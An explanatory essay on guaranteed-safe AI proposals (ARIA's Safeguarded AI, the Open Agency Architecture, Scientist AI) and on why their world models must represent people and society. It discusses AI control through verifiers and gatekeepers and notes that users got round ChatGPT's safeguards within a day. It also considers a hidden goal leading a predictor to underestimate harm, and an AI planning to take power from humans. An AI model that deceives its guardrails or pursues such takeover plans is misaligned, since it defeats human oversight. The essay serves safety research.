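# Modelling people and society in guaranteed-safe AI proposals

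## What guaranteed-safe AI is and why its world model includes people

Guaranteed-safe AI (GSAI) is a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI systems by letting an AI act on the world only when its behaviour carries a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that the chance of a specified harm stays below a small number. The guarantee depends on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's output would affect the world. A safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable, and with what probability. A verifier proves or bounds how far the AI meets the specification within the world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family and gave it its common definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. This position paper has seventeen authors, including the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart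 Russell. Several of them had been working on similar plans more or less separately until they discussed their work at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

People are the hard part of the world to model. Many of the harms that worry researchers depend on what somebody believes or does, such as when a patient follows bad advice or a rumour starts a bank run. A proof about such harms needs a model of how people read, believe and react, and nobody knows how to build one that is both accurate and open to checking.

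The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, has run a programme called Safeguarded AI along GSAI lines since mid-2024. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author, initially directed the programme and is now its technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, now directs it. ARIA uses the term "gatekeeper" for the safeguard that lets an action through only after verification.

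### What a guarantee adds to testing

Developers establish safety mostly by testing. They put many prompts to a finished model, or hire skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour (red-teaming), and then train away the failures they find. Such tests are much better at revealing problems than at showing that a model is safe. As *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's plan of August that year, explains, testers can try only a finite set of prompts, and users will try others or build the model into larger programs that the testers never saw. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

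Testing can also produce numerical estimates of safety. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. The estimate would then no longer hold, even though the car hadn't changed. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to make this problem worse, because using it is itself likely to create situations that no test has covered.

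Their remedy is to reason from an explicit model of the surroundings, as civil engineers do. According to the figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. With such a theory, an engineer can work out how a bridge will bear loads it has never been tested with. Dalrymple wants to do the same for AI, with a probabilistic bound that holds across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions rather than only the sample that a test covers.

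### Three components and a gate

The AI, which can be a complete black box, proposes an action or a policy (a rule for choosing actions). The verifier works out what the proposal would lead to in the world model and compares the result with the specification. The proposal goes ahead only if the chance of violating the specification is below the agreed threshold.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a podcast interview with co-authors Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, Ammann compares this with older ideas for "boxing" an AI by limiting how it can affect the world. A GSAI system can keep its powerful means of action but must pass the gate before using them. Goldhaber suggests that operators of power infrastructure might get a usable figure, such as a one-in-a-million chance that a plan takes the system outside its tolerances. Ammann would add a runtime monitor that compares incoming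 data with the world model and hands control to a simpler backup controller when the two disagree.

Dalrymple and colleagues also write the definition in symbols. Let $S$ be the possible states of the world, $A$ the AI's actions and $O$ its observations. A world model is then a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI observes next and which state the world moves to. (It returns a set so that a modeller who cannot put a probability on something can leave it open.) A specification $\psi$ gives each pair of policy $\pi$ and model $m$ a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1, which could be the probability that the policy avoids harm. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

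$\psi(\pi, m)$ is a statement about a policy inside a model, so a proof of it can be valid even if $m$ doesn't describe the real world. The verbal definition in the same paper provides the link to reality through three conditions. The specification should encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must supply a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification, overapproximating them if feasible.

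A sound overapproximation allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more, so anything the verifier proves safe in it is safe in reality. If the model omits a real path to harm, the proof can succeed and the harm can still happen. The third condition is still far from requiring a model of everything. According to the paper, the right amount of detail depends on the specification and on the setting in which the AI works. So whether people belong in the model depends on what the specification is about.

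### Two specifications

Some properties concern only an AI's inputs and outputs. An image classifier is adversarially robust if small, deliberate changes to a picture don't change its label, and an engineer can state that property without describing the world in which the picture was taken. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), the first version of the plan, gives this example and adds that no kind of physical safety can be stated that way. Physical safety depends on what the output leads to. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore distinguish input-output relations from input-outcome relations, and a verifier without a world model can handle only input-output relations.

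One example of a specification is "grid frequency stays within limits". Britain's alternating-current grid runs at about 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when consumption is lower. To check a controller against this specification, the verifier needs a model of generators, lines, batteries and load. At first sight, people enter this model only through the load, by switching things on. An engineer can estimate the load's range from past records without a theory of why people use electricity.

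Now take "this advice harms nobody". Suppose a chatbot tells a user that most people can safely miss a dose of some medicine. One reader feels reassured and takes the next tablet on time. Another concludes that the tablets are optional and stops. The words are the same in both cases, so no inspection of the words will separate the harmless outcome from the dangerous one. If $x$ is the text, $r$ a reader with all their circumstances, and $a$ what the reader goes on to do, the probability of harm breaks up as

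$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_{r}\sum_{a} P(r \mid x)\; P(a \mid x, r)\; P(\text{harm} \mid a, r, x).$$

Medicine can more or less supply the last factor, but the middle one requires a model of how people respond to what they read. The formula is also too simple, because it treats each reader alone. Readers pass advice on to relatives, and if a hundred thousand of them act on the same tip about a share or a scarce drug, they change the price or the supply for everyone else. The verifier then needs a societal world model, which includes how people, markets and institutions behave and respond.

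Dalrymple and colleagues use the chatbot as their own example of a specification that is hard to formalise. As a way round this, they consider requiring that the AI never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but that would take a reliable method for reading beliefs out of a black box. Another option is a measurable proxy for harm, but a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop doing so once an AI optimises for the proxy. The word "harm" is also vague, since people disagree about whether a given person has been harmed at all. In the interview, Ammann grants that the framework does not suit a "verifiably safe natural language chatbot", and Goldhaber's answer is "not yet".

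The sample applications in the 2024 paper differ in whether their world models include human behaviour. The world model for a self-driving car includes models of humans, "their preferences and objectives". The one for an AI that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment includes a model of the human body and of environmental causes of disease, but no model of whether patients do what the AI recommends. Perhaps the authors meant only that the treatment should work if a patient takes it, which is a much weaker specification than one about what happens to patients.

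Others have reached the same conclusion from different starting points. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, observes that researchers usually think of world models as models of physical things, and argues that a model used to veto an AI's outputs must also forecast the social and mental worlds, because unforeseen consequences occur there too. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues similarly, on a small scale, that avoiding obstacles is not enough for a robot because people change what they do in response to its path.

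### A specification of harm

ARIA's first thesis has a harm specification written out in full. It is an upper bound on the probability that somebody comes to harm under the AI who would have escaped it had the AI done nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \Omega}\Big[\exists v \in V:\ \text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S \mapsto \text{AIController})(\omega)\big) \wedge \neg\,\text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S \mapsto \text{DoNothing})(\omega)\big)\Big] < 10^{-4}$$

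Here $\omega$ is one possible outcome for everything unknown, such as the weather or which parts fail. The verifier considers two runs of the world model with the same $\omega$, one with the AI's controller in the slot $S$ (unrelated to the set of states above) and one with a controller that does nothing. The case counts against the AI if at least one person $v$ is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The probability of such a case, taken over all values of $\omega$, must be less than one in ten thousand.

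Under this wording, accidents that would have happened anyway do not count against the AI. Rescues do not offset injuries, so an AI that saves a hundred people but injures one bystander who would otherwise have been fine has failed in that case. A case with one victim also counts the same as a case with a million, so anyone worried about catastrophes would want a second, stricter bound for them.

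The comparison also requires causal knowledge, which a model can lack even if it predicts well. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a model may learn that poor visibility goes with collisions and still not help us work out what changes when visibility deteriorates. ARIA's formula needs a lot of causal knowledge about people. In the chatbot example, the second run is a world in which the reader never saw the answer. That reader might ask a pharmacist, or search the web and find something worse. Whether the chatbot's advice counts as harmful then depends on how a particular person would have behaved in a situation that never arose.

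Dalrymple's August 2024 version gives "Injured" as a sample predicate, which is easier to define than "Harmed". Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the current thesis, keeps the idea of bounding harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual".

### Six levels of world model

World models vary greatly in how much they can be trusted. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it, not by how likely anyone is to succeed.

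| Level | What serves as the world model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions about the world sit in the training data | A chatbot that its developer trains on text and corrects after testing |
| 1 | A black-box simulator that has learned from data | A neural network that predicts the next frames of driving video |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature | Bengio's plan for a network that samples causal theories according to their probability given the data |
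| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | An epidemic simulator that an AI drafts and epidemiologists check throughout |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A model of tamper-proof hardware that rests on proofs from physics |
| 5 | None; the specification covers every possible world | A proof that an algorithm multiplies any two integers correctly |

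Levels 0 and 5 use no world model, level 0 because nobody has written the assumptions down and level 5 because the proof doesn't need any. Most of what AI companies and the press now call "world models" belongs at level 1. Zou says these systems predict very well, but notes that they often leave out the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints on which a safety claim depends. Dalrymple's 2024 plan for ARIA aimed at levels 2 to 4. Models that machines learn from data and that engineers can also analyse formally are still largely an aspiration. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents them as a "vision" with some working pieces.

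The upper levels seem out of reach for models of people. Nobody can derive a shopper's next purchase from the laws of physics, and "this advice harms nobody" cannot hold in every possible world, because in some of those worlds people respond to any sentence by doing something terrible. The remaining options are an audited model at level 3, which experts can read but which may be badly wrong about people, and a learned model at level 1 or 2, which may predict better but be much harder to check.

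Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model will likely have to cover human behaviour in many cases, but they call it "dubious" to presuppose a model of that behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. Such a model, they remark, would itself amount to an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities in every area). Needing one inside a safeguard is awkward, because the safeguard is meant to spare people from having to trust such a system.

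They offer two ways to handle the problem. One is nondeterminism, which means listing a set of possible human behaviours without probabilities and requiring the proof to hold for each. The other is to mix levels in one system. They accept that level 5 rigour is unavailable for the social domain, so an engineer might model the system's sensors at that level and use a much weaker model for its interactions with society. Ammann describes the same policy in the interview, which is to be as rigorous as possible where the subject allows it and to account for more uncertainty elsewhere, including at the edges of a technical model, where people work on the system or otherwise interact with it.

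The weak part of the world model matters more when the specification relies on it more. Frequency limits may rely on it only a little, while a rule about advice relies on it almost entirely. The 2024 paper gives a simple bound. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a policy proved safe over $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over a thousand steps, an error rate of one in a million gives a bound of 99.9%, and one in a thousand gives 37%. It is hard to see how anyone would get a trustworthy $\epsilon$ for a model of society.

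Improving the verifier does not remove this problem. In mid-2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that current methods could not use this approach to give strong assurance about frontier systems, but recommended further work. AI has since progressed faster than ARIA expected when it began, and Ammann's thesis builds on AI agents that produce proofs quickly. Ammann writes that as these agents produce proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which humans still have to audit. A model of how readers take advice is one such assumption.

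### Five views and three questions

Researchers have drawn five different conclusions. Some think the model must cover society because much of the harm happens there. Others would leave human behaviour unspecified in the model and prove safety for everything people might do. ARIA is starting with narrow technical domains. Dalrymple's 2024 plan listed electricity grids among the possible first demonstrations, while Ammann's current thesis puts cybersecurity first, with energy among the domains to follow as the tools mature. A more drastic proposal is to keep AI outputs away from people. This would close the social channels, through which outputs affect the world by influencing what people believe or do. Some critics think useful guarantees about people are unachievable.

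Which of these is right depends largely on how well anyone can predict people and societies, and on whether an engineer can model an electricity grid without modelling the people who use it. It also depends on whether guarantees would make society as a whole any safer if they turn out to be possible only in narrow domains.

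## The view that the model must cover society

A verifier can count only the harms that its world model can represent. Suppose an AI that manages a city's water supply proposes to text every household that the water may be unsafe. If the text is sent, people buy up the bottled water, some give their children too little to drink, and fewer believe the next warning. A model limited to physics represents the text only as data moving through a phone network, so the verifier would count none of these harms.

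A proof based on a world model without people still relies on an assumption about them, which is that their reactions don't matter. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. An economist or a doctor can read and dispute even a crude model of people's reactions.

### The Open Agency Architecture

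The most ambitious plan of this kind, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, predates the term GSAI. Dalrymple published it in 2022 under the name davidad. Many experts and AI assistants would build a large formal model of the world, people with a stake in the result would bargain over what they want, and the project would then train and check an AI inside the model. That AI's task would be to end the period in which somebody could cause a catastrophe with advanced AI. The plan's name comes from Eric Drexler's idea of AI that works like an agency, with people and services in separate roles, rather than as a single agent. Dalrymple has since said that the ARIA thesis makes the draft largely outdated, but the draft still shows in detail what a broad model would be for.

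AI "modellers" would write pieces of the model from scientific data, and human experts would review them as programmers review each other's code. A version-control system would record who had approved what and where experts disagreed. Some modellers would look for events that the model allows but that would astonish a specialist, since these point to mistakes. "Elicitors" would help stakeholders state their wishes in the model's formal language, then look for outcomes that meet the stated wishes but that the stakeholders would hate.

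A training process would next search for policies that do well inside the model, while a verified simulator worked out how each policy could go wrong. A "bargaining solver" would calculate what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and choose one where no change could benefit one stakeholder without making another worse off. The stakeholders would then read reports on the chosen policy and on where the world was heading without it, and decide together whether to deploy it. The last two steps need a model of society, because calculating what a policy is worth to a fishing town requires some account of jobs and prices there, and a report on where the world is heading is largely a social forecast.

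Experts will often disagree about such forecasts, so the model would keep a set of probability distributions, as the GSAI definition later did. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set that the experts cannot rule out, a policy $\pi$ passes when

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{C}} P(\text{harm} \mid \pi) < \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the agreed limit. If some economists put the chance that a tariff causes mass unemployment at 10% and others at 30%, the verifier has to use 30%. A commenter on the draft explained the hope behind this. For any policy with a hidden harmful effect, the set should contain at least one model in which the effect shows up, and the policy then fails. The set must also be narrow enough that useful policies can pass.

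davidad rested the plan on four hypotheses. "Scientific sufficiency" means that people can train a purely descriptive model that is accurate enough about the dynamics that matter, and that a group of humans can understand as fully as scientists understand existing science. "Deontic sufficiency" means that a list of human-readable features exists such that keeping them all near zero makes survival very likely. Dalrymple's analogy was hearing, which you can protect by keeping the sound below 80 decibels without understanding music. The other two hypotheses are that AI can make formal checking fast enough without affecting its correctness, and that developers can train policies to work towards a fixed deadline without locking in their effects beyond it.

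The draft adds that if any hypothesis is false, the project will find out before deployment and the result will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is more plausible for the chemistry than for the social part, because chemists can test a predicted reaction in a laboratory, but nobody could observe in advance how a powerful AI would change the society that the model describes.

Dalrymple expected the modelling to be among humanity's largest scientific projects, with AI assistants going through some two million papers, and still to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Several readers doubted this even for the physical sciences. The comparison is weaker still for society, because the collider's builders knew what they had to build and the theory it was to test had existed for decades, while there is no comparable theory of economies or governments to translate into code.

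In 2023 a reader asked whether the simulations would cover only subjects like chemistry and biology or also human behaviour, economics and politics. The reader expected the latter, but feared that simulating hundreds of millions of intelligent agents would take too much computation. One of two supporters who had written a long explanation of the plan, which Dalrymple had proofread, replied that they did not know, but guessed at Dalrymple's view. They guessed that the AI must be proven not to hurt people, for instance with weapons, by removing oxygen or by raising radiation. The proof would need a mathematical model of human "boundaries" and a fine model of physics and chemistry, but only a coarser model of economics and politics, and the project should not simulate millions of people. The supporter would remain a bit sceptical until someone produced the model of boundaries or a convincing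 prototype.

This answer shrinks the social model by narrowing the specification. A list of physical injuries doesn't include a ruined currency or a stolen election. Yet in his own draft, Dalrymple wanted the specification to secure a minimum of good things, such as everyone having the resources for at least their previous standard of living. An AI could violate that requirement through wages and prices alone, so a coarse model of the economy might not be enough to check it. Even the narrower specification requires some modelling of human behaviour. Dalrymple thought that protecting boundaries would rule out deaths from pandemics, but how far an infection spreads depends on whom people meet and whether they stay at home when ill.

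About two years after their explanation appeared, supporters were still complaining that nobody had built a prototype of the whole architecture, not even a toy version in a video game. ARIA, which took up the approach, has since invited bids for small prototypes in settings such as Atari games.

The Gaia Network, proposed in December 2023, was meant to build a broad model from the bottom up. Farms, firms and regulators would each keep a small causal model of the system they knew, feed it live data, and link it to other models roughly as web pages link to each other. Rival models of the same system could coexist, and users would choose the ones that predicted better. The network's designers tested part of this in a pilot for farming and land-restoration projects, but had not fully implemented the economic incentives and measures of trust that a larger network would need. They also dropped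 the demand for strict formalisation, so the network wouldn't provide a proof, though it might improve decisions.

### A social model that people can read

The Open Agency Architecture doesn't specify what the social layer would consist of. Worden's more definite answer starts from how safety cases fail. Someone might claim that a neural network in a computer game is safe if no player becomes addicted, or that one in a taxi is safe if it drives better than humans and nobody can sabotage it. A competent safety engineer or a hostile lawyer can raise a long list of objections to each claim, many of them about what people do. Worden also wants safety measures to include slow damage to institutions such as the rule of law and a free press, which a physics engine has no variables for.

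Worden insists that engineers must be able to understand the model, and illustrates why with a thought experiment about a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a gigantic table of unknown origin. Even if the program passes 120 tests, nobody has reason to trust it on the next pair of numbers, because the only available theory of the program is the table itself. An ordinary calculator that passes the same tests deserves trust, because its short algorithm lets an engineer prove that it works for every pair. Worden thinks a large neural network is like the table, with billions of connection weights in place of the entries, and concludes that engineers must build the world model from symbolic parts or conventional software.

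By this standard, a theory is credible when it explains many more bits of data than it takes to state. Theories in natural science usually meet the standard. They also make predictions and have fairly clear limits. Newton's mechanics, for example, works at speeds far below that of light. Worden concedes that theories of society have none of these strengths. Their limits are fuzzy, few start from concise assumptions that have been systematically checked against large amounts of data, and a good one might well imply that human behaviour is unpredictable. Worden argues both that a guardrail must contain a model of society and that no existing theory of society meets the standard for one. Worden calls the task "a daunting research challenge".

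One part of it does exist, a program by Worden that models the "common ground" between two people talking, meaning what both know about their situation and about each other's knowledge. If Fred is the only other person in view and Ann tells Bob "he will come", both take "he" to be Fred, and both add to the common ground that Ann expects him. The program represents such facts as small labelled graphs with probabilities attached, and combines these graphs to work out what each utterance means. A mathematical theory of the program proves that the speaker's and the listener's versions of the common ground continue to match.

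Worden presents this as an existence proof that software can model the social side of conversation without neural networks. In the proposed system, a module of this kind would sit between the user and a chatbot, translate every message into facts, and block any conversation outside its certified range. Developers would widen the range gradually on the principle "If you don't understand it, don't let it happen". The program is evidence about how a listener arrives at a meaning, but not about what the listener does next. In the earlier example of the missed medicine, it could help show that a reader has understood the chatbot's sentence as reassurance. But whether the reader then takes the next tablet depends on beliefs and habits that may never be part of the common ground. Worden admits that people's guesses about what others think are highly unreliable, so a module built on them would be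 unreliable too.

### A learned distribution over theories

Yoshua Bengio would have a machine learn the theories instead. He and his colleagues set out the plan, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One component, the world model, proposes causal theories that could explain the available data. Another, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over those theories. Neither has goals of its own, if the training works as intended. For a proposed action $a$ and data $D$, the estimate of harm is

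$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T), \qquad P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\, P(T).$$

A theory $T$ gets more weight the shorter it is and the more likely it makes the data. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the risk that another AI's proposed action violates a plausible reading of the safety rules, and reject the action if the risk were too high.

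Averaging across theories suits a subject in which experts disagree. Suppose a theory with 99% of the weight implies that a bank's new advertising campaign is harmless, while a theory with 1% gives it a 5% chance of starting a run on the bank. The average probability of a run is 0.0005, five times the limit of one in ten thousand in ARIA's sample specification, so the guardrail blocks the campaign. Worden considers this a partial answer to the weakness of social science, because modest theories with broad predictions can still support cautious decisions. However, a few unlikely theories could block many harmless actions.

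Bengio's plan doesn't define how much of society the model should cover, but Worden believes he means to include it, and two documents also suggest this. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the system, mentions theories about how "sociological groups interact" among the things the system could learn. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that someone could misuse the system to model voters and the media to suppress opposition. Because a model good enough to foresee manipulation could also help someone manipulate people, the plan has a second copy of the system screen the first one's answers.

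According to the plan, such learning should be efficient because the rules of a system are often much simpler than the skill of answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, whereas strong play takes a large neural network. Once the system has the rules, it can generate unlimited practice examples. But nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for a society. The plan does allow for approximate theories. Because exact calculation takes so much computation, the system should favour chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules, and biology over chemistry for larger systems still. Similarly, it might use supply and demand to model prices and another theory to model riots. It would then need to learn where each theory stops working, which Worden says social scientists cannot state precisely.

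*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version of the design. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, a process called contextualisation separates measurements and proofs from "communication acts". If a minister says that inflation will fall, the training data record only that the minister said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether inflation will fall. This should keep the Predictor from simply imitating what people say. But most data outside formal science are communication acts, and evidence about people consists largely of what they have said. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor will judge truth well in subjects with few direct measurements, but they say this assumption still needs testing.

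Society also reacts to forecasts. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true, but a forecast that the bank will survive might also come true. Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor treat publishing a forecast as an event whose effects it can predict. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, separate code picks one using explicit criteria that people have audited. Somebody has to write those criteria, and the system's choice then helps determine whether the bank survives.

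In LawZero's toy example of the guardrail, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to serious harm. It compares that with the risk of not answering and withholds the answer. Unlike the 55% estimate, which is a matter of chemistry, the 30% estimate depends on who asks such questions, how many of them want to kill someone, and what they would do with the answer.

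Bengio would consider a model of society valid if its probabilities came close to those that ideal reasoning would draw from the data. Human experts need not understand all of the model, but the system should be able to explain its main reasons. This standard is weaker than the soundness that GSAI requires of its best world models. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a Predictor that underestimates harm in the coordinated way a hidden goal would require. The bound depends on assumptions about training and doesn't cover ordinary errors caused by too little data. They write that their theorems don't establish whether the data are good enough for the system to recognise the relevant hazards. Training can also miss a good theory. The 2025 plan would reduce that risk by supplying every theory that human scientists have proposed, but this wouldn't help with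 social mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

The learned model is still mostly a design. By early 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular scientific fields. As a stopgap, Bengio's group planned to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail, which would be easier to build but provide weaker assurances. The July 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm, and *AI Safety* (2026), published that September, still describes Scientist AI as a set of "design requirements". LawZero expects the system to monitor frontier AI and block harmful actions, so its first social forecasts may well concern how people use other AI systems.

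### From dangerous capability to a predictable world

All these plans face the objection that the world, and especially society, is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one. They also argue that the worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, for instance to take power from humans, and that such plans work only if the AI can foresee their results. They conclude that if AI can become that dangerous, it must be possible to create sufficiently accurate world models.

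This argument is strong against anyone who believes both that an AI could manipulate governments for years without a mistake and that nobody could ever predict how governments respond. But the AI's foresight may sit inside an opaque neural network, and the argument gives no reason to think that people could read it. Even if experiments show that AI predicts people well, accurate forecasts from an unreadable system don't give experts a model they can audit. The argument therefore does little for Worden, who wants readable parts. It helps Bengio more, since he would accept a learned predictor if its training gave it no reason to deceive.

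Planning harm also takes much less foresight than guaranteeing safety. The planner has to find only one route to harm that works, and can choose one where people are most predictable. A fraudster can ring a thousand pensioners and carry on with the few who believe the story, adjusting it as they answer, without knowing how every pensioner in the country would respond. The verifier, however, has to bound the harm from every plan it approves, including plans that depend on much less predictable behaviour.

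A defender of the argument can answer that a gate doesn't have to forecast everything, because it can reject whatever it cannot assess. A reliable plan depends on predictable reactions, so a gate whose model is as good as the planner's should recognise it, and can reject other plans as too uncertain. That seems right, and it may be the best form of the argument. But the gate must then be as capable as the AI it checks, a condition that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also sets for its guardrail.

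Finding a harmful plan that works one time in a hundred would take little understanding of society. Yet such a plan would exceed a limit of one in ten thousand by a factor of a hundred, and over a hundred independent attempts it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Some harms involve no plan, as when a chatbot gives the same bad advice to a million people. To keep such cases below the limit, the gate would have to block most actions whose effects on people it could not forecast closely. It would probably block the text message about the water even when the water really was unsafe.

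## The view that human behaviour can be left open in the model

Dalrymple and colleagues' main technical answer to the difficulty of modelling people is nondeterminism, which lets a world model include people without predicting what they will do. They write that such a model can remain interpretable, and a list of possible behaviours is easier to read than a neural network that forecasts behaviour.

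In the earlier water supply example, the verifier would have to show that the warning does no unacceptable harm even if every household hoards bottled water, so nobody would need to forecast how many will. Nobody has such a proof for a warning, but engineers have proofs of this kind for cars.

### Choice and chance

Suppose an automated car comes to a junction where another driver ought to give way. If the driver doesn't, the automated car has to brake hard, and one time in a thousand the road is too slippery for it to stop. Weather records can support that figure, but the driver's decision may depend on what the driver thinks of automated cars, and there may be no useful record of that.

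A purely probabilistic model also needs a probability that the driver pushes on. If 10% of drivers push on, the chance of a crash is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001. A model that uses nondeterminism leaves this probability out, so the verifier assumes that the driver pushes on, and the upper bound on the chance of a crash is 0.001. The modeller can also give a range for the probability. If between 5% and 30% of drivers push on, the chance of a crash is at most 0.0003.

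Suppose the safety specification allows a crash probability of up to 0.0005 per crossing. The verifier approves the crossing under the 10% estimate and under the range, but rejects it if the model leaves the driver's choice wholly open. If 60% of drivers actually push on, the real risk is 0.0006, which is within the open model's bound of 0.001 but above the specification's limit, so both approvals were mistakes.

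To put this generally, let $\sigma$ be a strategy, meaning a rule for what a person does in each situation, which may itself involve chance. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of strategies that the model permits. The guarantee is then

$$\text{for every } \sigma \in \Sigma:\quad P_\sigma(\text{harm}) \le \delta.$$

If people's actual strategy is in $\Sigma$, the bound holds in reality, even if nobody knows which strategy it is. With several people, as Dalrymple and colleagues specify, the verifier has to check every profile of behaviours in the set, including those in which everyone acts in the least favourable way at the same time.

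Adding strategies to $\Sigma$ makes the set more likely to contain what people really do. It can also raise the worst-case probability of harm, but cannot lower it, because the verifier has more cases to cover. A modeller who wants a more trustworthy assumption therefore has to accept a weaker bound or a more cautious AI.

### Sets of probability distributions

The range from 5% to 30% is a simple case of imprecise probability, which means working with a set of probability distributions, as the Open Agency Architecture would. Researchers call the set a credal set if it is closed and convex. A convex set contains every weighted mixture of any two distributions in it. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates this with a ball drawn from an urn, where the credal set is an interval $[q_{\min}, q_{\max}]$ for the probability that the ball is red. The interval gives an ordinary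 probability when its ends are equal and leaves the colour completely open when they are 0 and 1, so the same notation covers both chance and nondeterminism.

A single probability does not show whether the underlying odds are known. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, while another holds them in unknown proportions. A Bayesian, who describes all uncertainty with probabilities, gives red a 50% chance in both by symmetry. Yet many people prefer to bet on the urn whose contents they know. Economists call uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, when there are no good grounds for choosing a probability. Ammann wants ARIA's modelling language to represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and counts the move from probabilistic to imprecise models among the advances the programme seeks.

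Imprecise models are especially attractive for modelling people. A Bayesian learner's usual guarantees require the true environment to be among its hypotheses, and Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain why this fails when the environment contains agents as complex as the learner. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class $H$. A strategy that does well against everything in $H$ may lie outside $H$. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. With a credal set, the modeller can assume less, for example only that drivers push on at most 30% of the time. An imaginary adversary then picks the worst distribution that this assumption allows.

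Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, extends this idea to agents that learn and plan. Such an agent values each option by its lower expectation,

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}[f] = \inf_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}_P[f],$$

which is the average result $f$ under the least favourable distribution in the set $\mathcal{C}$, and chooses the option where this is highest. (The full theory adds a scale and an offset to each distribution.) Learning needs some care, because an agent that always expects the worst can regret its own plan halfway through. When an observation rules out some possible histories, ordinary Bayesian updating drops them. The infra-Bayesian rule carries their value forward in the offset, so that the plan the agent chose at the start still looks best later.

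*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this type. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case losses were smaller than those of standard learning agents. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor has already put a million dollars in a box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller prize behind. The puzzle is relevant because people can also respond to what they expect an AI to do. Aryal and colleagues give the example of human drivers who anticipate an automated car's driving style. Their agent handles only problems much simpler than traffic, with a few outcomes and no changing state.

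Computation is another limit. Kosoy and Pathak study a repeated game in which a learner picks an option and an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes from a credal set that the learner doesn't know. They found an efficient algorithm for a special case, in which the options and outcomes lie in balls and all the relationships are linear. Several small generalisations are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them in general unless P = NP. Even the efficient learner's guarantee suits safety poorly, because it allows losses while the learner is learning. Its total shortfall, compared with the best result it could have guaranteed if it had known the set, grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about a thousand over a million rounds, which a shop could accept if the losses were poor sales, but a gatekeeper could not if they were disasters.

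ARIA helped to fund an earlier paper in this line of work, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

### Software for checking imprecise models

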